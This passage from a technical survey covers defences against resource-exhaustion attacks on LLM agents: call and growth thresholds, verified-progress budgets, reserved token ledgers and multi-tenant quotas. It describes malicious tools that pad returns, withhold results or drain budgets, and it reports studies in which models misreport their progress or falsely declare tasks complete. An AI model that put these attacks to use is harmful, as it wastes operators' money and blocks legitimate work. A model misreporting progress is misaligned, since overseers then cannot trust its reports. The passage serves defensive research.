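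The host can also check whether the calls still produce anything new. *AgentLoop* (2026) points out that agents often continue to call a tool after its results have stopped changing, which only adds delay and lengthens the history. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests intervening when the agent's state has stayed the same for a set number of steps. This works well for a stuck agent, but a malicious tool can evade the check by returning different padding every time.

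Loops also happen without an attacker. In *RADAgent* (2026), which automates the analysis of DNA-sequencing data, an open model tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. The host responded by inserting a prompt for a summary 14 times over six sessions, and the loop ended in 12 of those cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached its call cap.

### From a threshold to a stop

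The host checks the thresholds between model calls. After each response, it adds the tokens and their cost to the running totals, runs any tool the model requested and assembles the next input. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the host does not send the next call.

The defence's leakage is the money spent before it stops the run. A host that relies on the provider's token counts gets them only after the customer has incurred the cost of the call. Estimating the input's size before sending it lets the host block an oversized call. The output's length cannot be known in advance, so a strict spending limit also requires an output cap on the next call.

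These checks add very little delay. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured a median of 4.4 microseconds for a set of four rules, excluding the time to count tokens or contact the provider. A judge such as SHIELD's takes far longer.

A false stop does less harm if the user can recover the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent that cannot finish should report partial results, explain what stopped it and save its state so that the task can resume. The terminal coding agent pauses on a repeated call and lets the user allow it or break the loop. A scheduled agent usually runs with nobody watching to make that choice.

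### Four rules for one run

Zhang, Xia and colleagues combine four rules, which they label D1 to D4. Each has strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

| Rule | What it limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, prompt size | Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| | Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| D2, growth | Increase in input from one call to the next | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
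| | The same increase, relative to the first input | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| D3, calls | Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| | Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| D4, spending | Cost of the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth rule compares successive inputs. At the moderate setting, the host stops the run if:

growth > 10,000 tokens, or (growth > 2,000 tokens and growth ÷ first input > 3)

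The relative limit makes the rule stricter for runs that start with a small input. The host allows the input to grow by 2,000 tokens if the first input has fewer than about 670 tokens, by three times the first input if it has between 670 and 3,330, and by 10,000 tokens if it has more.

The example run above starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 5,000 with every tool return. The growth rule allows up to 6,000, so it never stops this run. But the fifth input has 22,000 tokens, which exceeds D1's limit for one turn. If the host estimates the input's size in advance, it refuses the fifth call, and the model has read 38,000 tokens in total. If the host waits for the provider's count, the model will have read 60,000.

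The model's price heavily affects when the spending rule triggers. At $3 per million input tokens, ignoring output tokens and cache discounts, the example exceeds ten cents on the fourth call. At $0.15 per million, the list price that Zhang, Xia and colleagues give for Mistral Small 4, it exceeds ten cents only on the 17th. A limit set in dollars caps spending on both models, but it lets the attacker use about 20 times as much computation on the cheaper one.

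### Replaying recorded attacks

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested the rules on 41 recorded attacks, each lasting several turns. Software read the token counts from each recording and determined when the rules would have stopped the run. The rules would have stopped all 41 attacks at each of the three settings.

Replay is a reasonable test here because a live run would have matched the recording until the host stopped it. But the recordings cannot show how attackers would adapt once they knew about the rules. The result also doesn't mean that every stop was cheap, because at the relaxed setting a run can spend 50 cents before the spending rule applies.

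The growth rule acted first in 40 of the 41 attacks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues separately tested the rules by removing one at a time and replaying one example of each of their six types of attack at the moderate setting. Removing the growth rule raised the cost at the time of the stop from 0.8–2.4 cents to 10–15.1 cents for five of the six. Removing any other rule changed nothing. The recordings therefore provide little evidence about the other three rules, although researchers triggered those with additional sequences built to fit the thresholds.

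The sixth attack spread its calls over several tools and had cost 12.8 cents by the time it went over the limits, with or without the growth rule. The total was above the ten-cent spending limit because the rules can block only the call that follows an expensive one.

In live sessions across five combinations of provider and model, the rules stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next call, and a provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two. In another live test, the rules blocked all ten attacks and let the agent complete all 20 benign tasks. But each of those tasks took four steps, so none could reach the moderate limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls.

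### False stops and a flat ceiling

At the moderate setting, the growth rule stopped two of 1,050 benign runs, or 0.19%. The runs covered only 210 scenarios, each tried on five combinations of provider and model, and they were short, averaging about three turns. Both false stops happened because the first input was very small, so a modest increase was large relative to it.

The 0.19% false-stop rate is for the growth rule alone, while the 123 successful stops come from all four rules together. The two results therefore don't show that the full set catches every attack with that false-stop rate.

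Zhang, Xia and colleagues then changed the calculation so that a very small first input counts as a larger one. This removed both false stops. They used six recorded attacks to compare the adjusted rule with a flat limit of 20,000 tokens on the input.

| Measure | Adjusted growth rule | Flat 20,000-token ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| False stops in 1,050 benign runs | 0 | 0 |
| Average turn at which the attack stopped | 2.33 | 4.67 |
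| Average leakage, as a share of the attack's full cost | 5.1% | 26.1% |

The growth rule is faster than a flat ceiling because it can react to the first large return, while the ceiling acts only after enough text has accumulated. If an attack would have cost a dollar, an average of about 5 cents would still be spent with the growth rule and 26 cents with the ceiling.

The adjusted rule's perfect score on benign runs is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the rule after seeing which runs it had wrongly stopped. The original rule had slightly lower leakage, at 4.1%, but wrongly stopped two benign runs. Leakage percentages also depend on how long the recorded attack continued, so the same early stop gives a lower percentage when the recording is long and expensive.

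Neither threshold would suit every agent. The Wikipedia articles in the FreshQA tests averaged about 11,000 tokens, so a research agent that opened one in full would probably trigger the moderate growth rule immediately. In the coding tests by Lee and colleagues, three of the five models averaged between 127,500 and 334,300 tokens per problem without any attack. Most of those runs would probably exceed D1's moderate limit of 50,000 input tokens per session. Zhang, Xia and colleagues advise operators to set their own values instead of copying the experimental ones.

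### When long tasks look like attacks

The moderate limit on consecutive tool calls stopped all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at turn six. All of them had previously finished without the limit. A limit that seems harmless on three-turn tasks can therefore prevent an agent from finishing longer ones.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues replaced this limit with one that accounts for growth in the retained history, so many consecutive calls no longer end a run by themselves if the history is growing normally. The revised rules still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, and the call limit no longer interrupted any of the 60 workflows. But these workflows had guided the design of the new limit, so they do not show how well it would work on unfamiliar tasks.

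The ten-cent spending limit still stopped seven of the 60. Raising it for every run would also give attackers more to spend, so Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried releasing more money only after the host confirmed the agent was making progress.

### Budgets that grow with verified progress

Every run starts with a budget of 10 cents. In the main test, each task had ten milestones, which the agent had to reach in a fixed order. The host raised the budget to 13 cents after seven verified milestones and to 16 cents after all ten, which left extra money for the final answer.

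Ordinary code on the host checked progress by comparing the agent's results with exact facts the researchers had fixed in advance. Progress could only move forward, so repeating a step did not add to it. A task counted as complete if the agent had reached all ten milestones and its final answer matched the stored one exactly.

In the test, an agent running on Mistral Small 4 attempted each of 24 tasks twice, once under a fixed ten-cent limit and once under the growing budget, with the other three rules switched off.

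| Measure | Fixed limit | Growing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks stopped before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per session | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |
| Cost per completed task | 18.3 cents | 12.3 cents |

Sessions cost slightly more with the growing budget than with the fixed limit, but each completed task cost a third less, because the fixed limit cut off more tasks after money had been spent on them. Of the 21 tasks with usable results under both policies, nine had different outcomes, and the growing budget did better in all nine. If the policies were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur about 0.4% of the time.

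The experiment doesn't show that verification caused the improvement, because the growing budget also let the agent spend up to 16 cents. Zhang, Xia and colleagues did not test a fixed 16-cent limit, which might have let the agent complete just as many of these benign tasks. Verification should help by keeping the budget at ten cents when a run makes no progress, but the comparison included no attacks.

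Caching also affected the result. Under the fixed limit, the agent completed four of 12 tasks when that policy ran first, and nine of 12 when it ran second and could benefit from text already in the provider's cache. Under the growing budget, the agent completed 11 of 12 in either order. A dollar limit that is just large enough with a warm cache may therefore be too small without one.

A smaller test used 12 other tasks on a different provider, Cerebras. With the growing budget, the agent completed nine and the defence interrupted none. Zhang, Xia and colleagues then applied a fixed ten-cent limit to the recorded sessions, which reduced the completed tasks to seven.

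Tying the budget to verified progress is most useful against attacks that delay the real work. The malicious tool in *Beyond Max Tokens* withholds its result until the end of the chain of tool calls, so a run that depended on that result would receive no extra budget until then. If a malicious tool instead delivered each fact on time but surrounded it with padding, the agent would reach real milestones and the host would release the full budget. The loss could then reach the hard limit of 16 cents, plus any overrun on the last call.

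### Why a progress report is not enough

Relying on the tool or the model to report progress is simpler but unreliable, because a malicious tool can return whatever keeps the run going. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the malicious tool's intermediate replies present needless calls as normal steps towards the result, and the agent has no independent way to check this.

A model's own report of its progress is also unreliable, even without an attacker. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested models on customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. Each model had to label its messages with the current stage of the task, and the paper compared these labels with the actual state of the simulated environment.

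GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 correctly reported their stage of the task at least 87% of the time before they had changed anything and after the task was complete. In between, they were correct only 6% to 12% of the time and mostly named a stage they had already passed. A host that relied on these reports could deny a legitimate run more money when the run needed it.

GPT-6 Astra showed a different weakness. After the researchers removed formatting that their software could not read, all of its labels were correct during the task, but only 48% were correct after completion. The incorrect labels all described the finished task as unfinished. A host that used these labels to decide whether to continue might pay for more calls after the work was done.

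A model's report can also change when the state of the task does not. In a separate experiment with nine models, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The models then wrongly declared the task complete 64.4% of the time, up from 6.2%. This shows that a change in context can strongly affect what a model reports. The experiment did not involve an attack, but a malicious tool can also change the context.

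Wang and colleagues recommend checking progress reports against independent evidence wherever it exists. For a coding agent, the evidence could be tests that now pass. For a shopping agent, it could be an order in the shop's database, provided the attacker does not control the database.

The milestone experiment had unusually good evidence of the agent's progress, because the researchers already knew every fact it was supposed to find. A user who asks an agent to research an open question usually can't list those facts in advance. If the host has no other reliable way to check progress during the run, it has to set the task's budget without that information.

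## Token budgets for a whole task

A task budget is a single limit on everything a task uses, including model calls by any agent and any work the host restarts. The limits described so far apply to one call or one run, but a task can contain many calls and runs.

### How fresh allowances add up

Suppose the host allows each agent 50,000 tokens per run. A coordinating agent passes work to four sub-agents, and each of those passes parts of it to four more. Together, the 21 agents can use 1.05 million tokens without any exceeding its limit. If the host retries every failed agent up to twice, and each attempt starts a new set of sub-agents, the task can use 23.6 million tokens over 471 runs. Replanning also raises the total if the host treats a revised plan as a new run and resets the counter.

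Such overruns also happen by accident. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from the public records of 21 agent projects. In a wider list of 110 entries, which also includes requests for missing budget features, retry loops were the most common cause (27 entries), and 11 entries involved delegation to other agents. These counts are rough, because two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately. The largest loss was about $2,150. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a case in which two research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000.

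A limit on the number of steps doesn't reliably control spending, because steps vary in cost. Khan ran a retry loop under the step limits of three common frameworks, with a spending target of about half a cent. In the worst case, spending exceeded the target by 1,395%.

### Budgets the model sees and budgets the host enforces

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that shows the model a countdown of the tokens left for the whole agent loop. The countdown helps the model pace its work and finish in an orderly way, but nothing enforces the budget. If the budget is far too small, the model may decline the task or stop early.

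The countdown also counts each token only once, even though the host resends the history with every call. In the earlier example of 20 calls with 5,000-token returns, it would count 95,000 tokens of tool output, while the provider would bill 990,000 input tokens. An attack that makes the model reread old text would therefore barely affect the countdown.

Anthropic also offers an enforced budget, which Avilla (2026) demonstrates for developers in *Budgets*. The platform adds up the list price of all model use in a session, including use by sub-agents, and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap. It checks between requests, so the request that crosses the cap still finishes. In the demonstration, a research agent with a cap of 10 cents had spent 12 cents when it paused. The overshoot could presumably be larger if several sub-agents have requests under way when the total reaches the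 cap. To prevent any overshoot, the host has to set aside the maximum possible cost of each call before sending it.

### One grant for each subtask

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, combine such reservations with a fixed plan of the task. Their defence is meant for managed services such as customer support, where the operator controls the host, model access and tool connections.

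Before the agent starts, the host loads a graph of subtasks. For a customer who wants to exchange an item, the subtasks might be to identify the customer, check the order and make the exchange. The graph specifies which subtasks must come before others, which tools the agent may use for each, and how the host tests whether each is complete. The agent can plan and replan within a subtask, but it cannot add subtasks or otherwise change the graph, and it never sees the completion tests.

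The host runs each subtask's completion test on the application's own records, such as the order database. If the subtask passes, the host unlocks the subtasks that depend on it. A claim of success from the model or a tool has no effect on the result.

The host then uses fixed rules to assemble a short handoff from facts that are still valid, and replaces the conversation with it. If the necessary facts exceed the handoff's length limit, the host rejects the handoff instead of silently dropping some of them.

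Each subtask receives a single grant of tokens. A retry, a restart, a new plan or a different agent must use what remains of that grant, which prevents the multiplication in the example above. Verified progress unlocks the next grant but never raises the total, unlike in the growing budget that Zhang and colleagues tested in *Persistent Billable State*.

### The ledger and its bound

All model calls pass through a gateway, the part of the host that keeps the accounts. Before sending a call, the gateway calculates a quote, the most tokens the call could use:

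quote = counted input + safety margin + maximum output

It reserves this amount from the subtask's account, or refuses the call if the account holds too little. After the call, it records the tokens used and returns the rest to the account.

The next table follows one call under a cap of 200,000 tokens. The host has set aside 20,000 of these for recovery after interruptions. The call has a quote of 22,000 tokens (6,000 for input, including the margin, and 16,000 for output) but uses 7,500. Figures in the table are in thousands of tokens.

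| Step | Used | Reserved | Subtask account | Unallocated | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 20 |
| Grant to the subtask | 0 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 20 |
| Reservation for the call | 0 | 22 | 38 | 120 | 20 |
| Settlement after the call | 7.5 | 0 | 52.5 | 120 | 20 |
| End of the subtask | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 172.5 | 20 |

Each row adds up to 200,000, because every step only moves tokens between columns. If H is the cap, then at all times:

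H = used + reserved + subtask accounts + unallocated + recovery pool

None of these amounts can become negative. The gateway refuses any grant or reservation that the relevant account cannot cover, and a call never uses more than its quote, so the reservation always covers the settlement. The tokens used therefore cannot exceed H. This limit holds regardless of how the attacker behaves, how often the tools fail or how well the operator has chosen the grants.

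### What the bound assumes

The bound covers only calls that pass through the gateway. If a summariser or guardrail calls a model directly, those tokens are not counted. The bound also holds only if the attacker cannot change the ledger, the completion tests or the graph.

The gateway needs a reliable upper estimate of the input before it sends a call. Khan estimated token counts from the length of the text, and for Anthropic's models the estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88. Doubling the estimate provided enough margin, but reservations then averaged 6.2 times the actual cost. Counting with the exact tokenizer reduced this to 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added about one to two seconds to each call.

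The provider also has to enforce the output limit and report usage truthfully. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, arguing that providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation says their output limits include reasoning, so operators should test the limit on each model they use. If a call exceeds its quote, the gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* ends the run, but the bound no longer holds for that run.

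Agents that work in parallel can exceed a shared token budget. If two agents both see 10,000 tokens left and each use 8,000, they go over by 6,000. Khan reproduced this error with a simple shared counter, and the budget was exceeded in all 30 runs. It was never exceeded when a lock allowed only one agent to update the counter at a time.

Lost replies can cause overspending even when the accounts are locked. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a budget for two payments, divided between workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but receives no reply, so the host assumes the payment failed and refunds A's share, which B then spends. If A's payment did go through, the workers have made three payments on a budget for two.

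Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the tokens reserved until the gateway has confirmed the call's outcome. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that counts a call with an unclear outcome at its maximum usage when no better measurement is available. Both rules keep a task within its cap but can leave a legitimate task with fewer tokens than it should have.

H limits tokens and doesn't directly limit spending. Input, cached input and output tokens have different prices, and the ledger excludes tool fees. Multiplying H by the highest token price gives an upper limit on the model bill. Chen and colleagues limit tools separately, to 400 calls per run and 120 seconds per call.

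### Setting the grants from benign runs

A grant has to cover reservations as well as actual use. Suppose a subtask needs three calls that each have a quote of 22,000 tokens but use only 7,500. They use 22,500 tokens in total, but the grant has to be at least 37,000, because the account must still hold 22,000 for the third call after the first two have used 15,000.

Chen and colleagues measure this requirement for each subtask in recorded benign runs. They take the highest requirement in each training task and set a baseline at the 95th percentile of these values. To estimate how far the baseline might fall short on unfamiliar tasks, they divide the training tasks into five groups and compare each task with a baseline calculated from the other four groups. The task's score is the number of tokens by which its most demanding subtask exceeds that baseline.

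They then sort the n scores from smallest to largest and choose the one at this position:

position = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the share of tasks the operator will allow to exceed the budget. With α = 0.1 and 40 tasks, the formula gives 36.9, so the rule selects the 37th smallest score. With the same α and eight tasks, it gives 8.1, which rounds up to 9. Eight tasks are too few because there is no ninth score.

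The reference budget is the chosen score plus a baseline recalculated from all the training tasks. If the baseline is 50,000 tokens and the score is 8,000, the reference budget is 58,000, and a 2% margin brings the grant to 59,160. The host grants more if the subtask's first call has an unusually high quote.

Each score reflects a task's most demanding subtask, so α is a share of whole tasks. If it were a share of individual subtasks, many more tasks would be interrupted, just as a cap that cuts off 1% of calls interrupts far more than 1% of runs.

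The formula resembles one from conformal prediction, a statistical method that can guarantee, without assuming a particular distribution, how often new cases stay within a limit. Chen and colleagues do not claim this guarantee. Their scores come from five different baselines, and they add the result to a sixth. The calibration would also provide little information about tasks unlike those in the training set.

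Their experiments used α = 0.05, which requires at least 19 training tasks. They calibrated separately for each domain of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Their rule gives an infinite score to any training task the agent failed to complete, and it provides no budget if the chosen score is infinite. The table shows how many training tasks the agent can fail in each domain with a budget still available, and the range of success rates on test tasks without an attack.

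| Domain | Training tasks | Position of the chosen score | Failures tolerated | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 23 | 23rd | 0 | 90–100% |
| Retail | 60 | 58th | 2 | 64–92% |
| Telecom | 210 | 201st | 9 | 84–91% |
| Banking knowledge | 58 | 57th | 1 | 45–50% |
| Mock | 3 | 4th | Too few tasks | 100% |

If the agents did about as well on the training tasks as on the test tasks, the rule would have given no budget for retail, telecom or banking. It could not have given one for Mock in any case. Chen and colleagues still report results for all five domains and do not explain the discrepancy. They may have rerun failed tasks until the agent succeeded, or left those tasks out. Either way, the budgets would reflect only tasks the agent could solve.

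The method also sets the same reference budget for every subtask in a domain. A simple lookup can therefore receive as many tokens as the most demanding step, and an attacker who reaches it can waste the tokens the lookup doesn't need.

### Results on τ²-bench

Chen and colleagues compared their defence with an agent that followed the same graph but had none of the budgets or controls. The table gives results for Qwen3.8-Flash, averaged over the test tasks, with each attack at its strongest setting. The researchers fixed these attacks in advance.

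| Attack | Tokens, graph only | Tokens, full defence | Success, graph only | Success, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Oversized tool return | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Not stated | 3 points lower than graph only |
| Persistent context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| Induced errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence worked best against oversized returns, where it cut token use by 76.9%. With the defence, attacked runs used about 1.2 times as many tokens as runs without an attack, compared with 5.1 times for the unprotected agent. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defence cut token use by about 74%. When that model was not under attack, its success rate was 86% with the defence and 83% without it.

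The defence reduced average token use by 22.5% against persistent context, in which extra text stays in the history. But the agent's success rate also fell by 14 points, so the average tokens per completed task (average tokens divided by the success rate) rose from about 482,000 to about 495,000. If each setting covered all 127 test tasks, chance alone would not usually produce such a large drop in success.

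The persistent-context attack was surprisingly weak. Four 128 KiB insertions raised the unprotected agent's average token use by only 95,000, while a single oversized 64 KiB return raised it by 106,000. Some of the attacked runs may have ended early, since the success rate fell from 76% to 57%. The attack also placed its text in messages labelled as coming from the user, which an attacker who controls only a tool normally cannot do.

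Induced errors added little to the bill, so the defence could save little. The 5-point difference in success could be due to chance.

The experiment does not show how much the budgets contributed. The gateway also limits the size of tool returns, and the handoffs discard old text, so these measures may account for much of the saving on oversized returns. Chen and colleagues did not test either measure alone or compare their defence with a flat cap on the whole task. They also do not state the values of H, so it is unclear how close any run came to the limit.

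### Exhausting the budget on purpose

A hard budget also lets an attacker make the host stop a task that would otherwise have succeeded, by using up the tokens the agent needs. Chen and colleagues include this among the attacker's possible goals, whereas Li and colleagues would count it as a success for the defence.

Reserving tokens in advance makes this attack easier. In the ledger example, the subtask has 52,500 tokens left after its first call. If a padded tool return raises the next input to 40,000 tokens, the quote is 56,000 tokens, so the gateway refuses the call. The subtask stops with most of its grant unused, and the victim hasn't paid for the model to read the padding. A size limit on tool returns would block this version, but several smaller returns could have the same effect.

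Chen and colleagues respond with a recovery pool that all subtasks share. It holds 10% of H and never refills. After an interruption, the host stops ordinary work, checks which actions have taken effect and builds a fresh context from verified facts, leaving out the content it has isolated. The agent then continues with tokens from the pool. If it could draw on the ordinary budget instead, an attacker could cause interruptions to obtain more tokens.

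The next table shows how much recovery helped with Qwen, averaged over the four strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Interrupted subtasks completed | Share of pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent context | 21% | 58% | 77% | 39% |
| Oversized tool return | 23% | 64% | 81% | 19% |
| Induced errors | 31% | 55% | 59% | 32% |

With the controls but no recovery, the agent completed fewer than a third of its tasks, whereas the unprotected agent completed 57% even under the strongest persistent-context attack. The objection therefore describes a real effect, since the controls alone turned many attacks on token use into failed tasks. Recovery reversed most of this effect, although the test does not show whether the extra tokens or the fresh context helped more.

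All subtasks in a run share a pool of at most three recovery attempts, so an attacker who can interrupt a necessary subtask four times can end the task. This may be why the defence did worst against four insertions of persistent text. An attack on an early subtask can also use up the pool, leaving no attempts to recover from an ordinary fault later.

An attacker who controls a tool the task needs could always make the task fail by withholding the tool's result. Budgets matter more when the attacker controls something incidental, such as one of several web pages, because exhausting the budget lets that attacker stop the whole task too. The host could reduce this risk by dropping the incidental source during recovery.

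An operator can also resume a paused task by raising the cap. In Avilla's demonstration, the session kept its files and conversation, and the agent finished its work under a new cap of $5. But if software raises the cap automatically, the attacker gets a new allowance each time.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a continuously refilling budget for a related problem, the permissions that agents hold. An agent that exhausts this budget falls back to a small set of basic permissions. A token budget that refilled in the same way would let a drained agent resume without human help, but it would limit the rate of token use instead of the total, so a longer attack could use more tokens.

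### Other resource contracts for agents

Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* uses a similar rule for delegation, in which the combined budgets of sub-agents may not exceed their parent's. The parent typically keeps 10% to 15% in reserve, and unused tokens return to a shared pool. The host counts tokens only after each action, so one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the host stopped it. Reserving the maximum number of tokens each call could use would have prevented this.

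On 70 programming problems, these contracts reduced average use from 34,606 to 3,461 tokens. The success rate was 52.9% with contracts and 60.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The contracts allowed three rounds of revision instead of six. Token use without them varied so widely that a few very long runs probably account for much of the saving.

Khan uses Rust to prevent accounting mistakes. A program does not compile if it copies a budget or spends it after passing it to another agent. For a single agent, a four-line counter with the same cost estimate stayed within the cap equally well, so Rust's checks are useful mainly for parallel agents, where a programmer might forget to lock the shared counter.

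*Concordat* (2026) describes another system that splits a parent agent's budget when the parent hands work to a sub-agent. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own budget by giving a sub-agent a negative one. *Agent libOS* instead charges each use to the agent and to every agent above it, so a limit on the top agent applies to all the work below it.

Both approaches become harder when agents lose contact with one another. Zhu and Wang prove that if two disconnected workers are each free to spend the same unit, they could both spend it. The host has to divide the budget beforehand, and one worker may then run out while another has tokens to spare.

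These systems address much the same accounting problem as *Bounded Autonomy*, but their tests cover different failures: runaway loops (Ye and Tan), overruns and programming errors (Khan), and crashes and lost messages (Zhu and Wang). None of the three papers tested a tool designed to exhaust the budget.

### Tasks that do not fit a fixed graph

A fixed graph suits tasks whose steps the operator knows in advance and whose results appear in records the host can check. Changing a flight or returning a purchase usually meets both conditions.

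Open-ended research usually meets neither. Avilla's agent had to describe the market for a type of software and keep working until it was confident its report was complete. The companies it needed to investigate depended on what it found, and no database could confirm that the report had left nothing out. Similar problems arise when an agent looks for the cause of a software fault or investigates a security breach, because each finding determines the next step. Tests can confirm that the fault is fixed, but they can't show which files the agent needed to read to find it.

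Budgets for such tasks are also harder to set. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that a coding agent's most expensive run generally used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest run on the same problem. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites differences of up to 30 times between identical runs. It also found that a single trial run, costing 11 cents, reduced the typical error in predicting a coding task's token use from 161% to 36%. A trial run could therefore help set a budget for an unfamiliar task, but only if it is free of hostile content, since an attacker who inflated the trial's token use would also raise the budget.

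The bound on total use does not require a graph. An operator can treat an open-ended task as one large subtask and still reserve, settle and return tokens under a single cap. Without smaller grants, though, an attack at any point can use the whole amount. Avilla's agent spent $1.83 in total to finish its report, so the $5 cap would have left an attacker up to $3.17 to waste.

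## Quotas and scheduling across users

A task budget limits what one agent can use, but most agents run on models shared by many customers. One user's long generation can delay everyone else's requests, so the operator also needs limits on each user and rules for dividing the hardware among them.

### How one request slows another

A model generates one token at a time, so serving a single user leaves much of the graphics processor (GPU) idle. The server therefore combines requests into a batch and generates one token for each request at every step.

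In older systems, a batch had to wait for its longest request to finish. Modern serving software such as vLLM uses continuous batching, in which a new request replaces each one that finishes. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects honest users from requests with very long outputs. When 50% to 75% of requests were hostile, honest users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

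The slower generation comes from the KV cache, the server's store of intermediate results. At every step, the GPU reads the cache of every request in the batch, so a long request slows the short ones in the same batch. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) calls this a batching externality. This effect probably also explains how the attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* slowed a harmless workload without filling the cache.

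The cache also takes up memory. Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, gives its size per token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key/value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The key-value cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token for a model with 32 layers, eight key/value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number. A 1,000-token conversation therefore takes 0.13 gigabytes, and a 32,000-token conversation takes 4.2 gigabytes. A GPU with 24 gigabytes free can hold about 180 of the short conversations or five of the long ones.

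Delays become severe once this memory is full. A server that admits requests strictly in order will hold up the whole queue if the next request needs more memory than is free. The server may also discard the cache of a running request and rebuild it later, which uses more computation. An attack that kept memory full raised honest users' average wait for a first token from 0.15 seconds to between 11 and 36 seconds on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 to about 100 seconds on Gemma3-12B.

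Wang and colleagues conclude that older attacks, which only lengthen the output, are largely ineffective against modern servers. Their results support this only while the server has free memory. In their main comparison, one of these older attacks raised the average wait on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.08 to 13.3 seconds. More hardware helps, and spreading a model over eight GPUs neutralised their new attack at the strength they tested.

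### Equal requests, unequal tokens

Suppose users A and B each send ten requests a minute, with 200 input tokens per request. Each answer to A is 200 tokens long, and each answer to B is 8,000, so A uses 4,000 tokens a minute and B uses 82,000. Both set an output cap of 16,000 tokens, and the server generates 50 tokens a second for each request. The table shows how many requests each user can run per minute under different limits.

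| Limit per user | When the service charges it | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests a minute | On arrival | 10 | 10 |
| 30,000 tokens a minute, by actual use | Input at the start, output as the model generates it | 10 | 10 at first, fewer than 4 on average |
| 30,000 tokens a minute, by output cap | Before the request starts | 1 | 1 |
| 2 requests at a time | From start to finish | 10 | Fewer than 1 |
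| Fair share of a busy server | Input at the start, output as the model generates it | 10 | About 3 |

A request-rate limit treats the two users alike, although B uses about 20 times as many tokens. It can also waste capacity, because the service turns away a user who has reached the limit even when the server is idle (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, 2024).

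A token-rate limit reflects the difference between A and B, but the service has to apply it without knowing how long each answer will be, because the model can stop after any token. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Rate limits* (late 2026), the company counts output tokens as the model generates them and ignores `max_tokens`. This suits A, but B can start all ten requests before the count reaches the limit.

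OpenAI's *Rate limits* explains that a request counts against the token limit in advance, as either its output cap or an estimate based on the length of its text, whichever is larger. A high cap therefore uses up the allowance even if the answer is short. If a developer follows OpenAI's advice to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, at most six requests fit within a limit of 150,000 tokens a minute. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* recommends against setting the cap much higher than a request needs.

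Anthropic's standard input rate limits exclude tokens read from the prompt cache. If 80% of input comes from the cache, a customer with a limit of two million tokens a minute can process ten million a minute. The customer still pays for the cached tokens, so an attack that makes an agent reread a long history can raise the bill while using little of the rate limit.

### Limiting requests in progress

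A concurrency limit caps how many requests a user can have running at once. The average number in progress follows from how often requests arrive and how long they last:

requests in progress = requests per minute × average duration in minutes

User B's answers take 160 seconds each, so at ten requests a minute B has about 27 in progress. User A's take four seconds, and A rarely has more than one or two in progress. A limit of two concurrent requests per user hardly affects A but restricts B to fewer than one request a minute. The server doesn't have to predict the output length, because a slot becomes free only when a request finishes. If B is a legitimate user with hard problems, though, B will wait much longer for results.

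The limit also counts a request with a short history the same as one that fills gigabytes of memory. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest capping each customer's share of the KV cache. They add that letting smaller requests go ahead of one that does not yet fit can avoid most queue blocking.

Cunningham, of the software company DataRobot, combines several of these checks in a gateway that decides whether to admit each request. The gateway checks how many requests the customer has in progress and whether the input plus the output cap fits the customer's remaining token allowance. When the server is full, the gateway also rejects requests from lower-priority customers. It records actual use after each request finishes, much like the task ledger described above.

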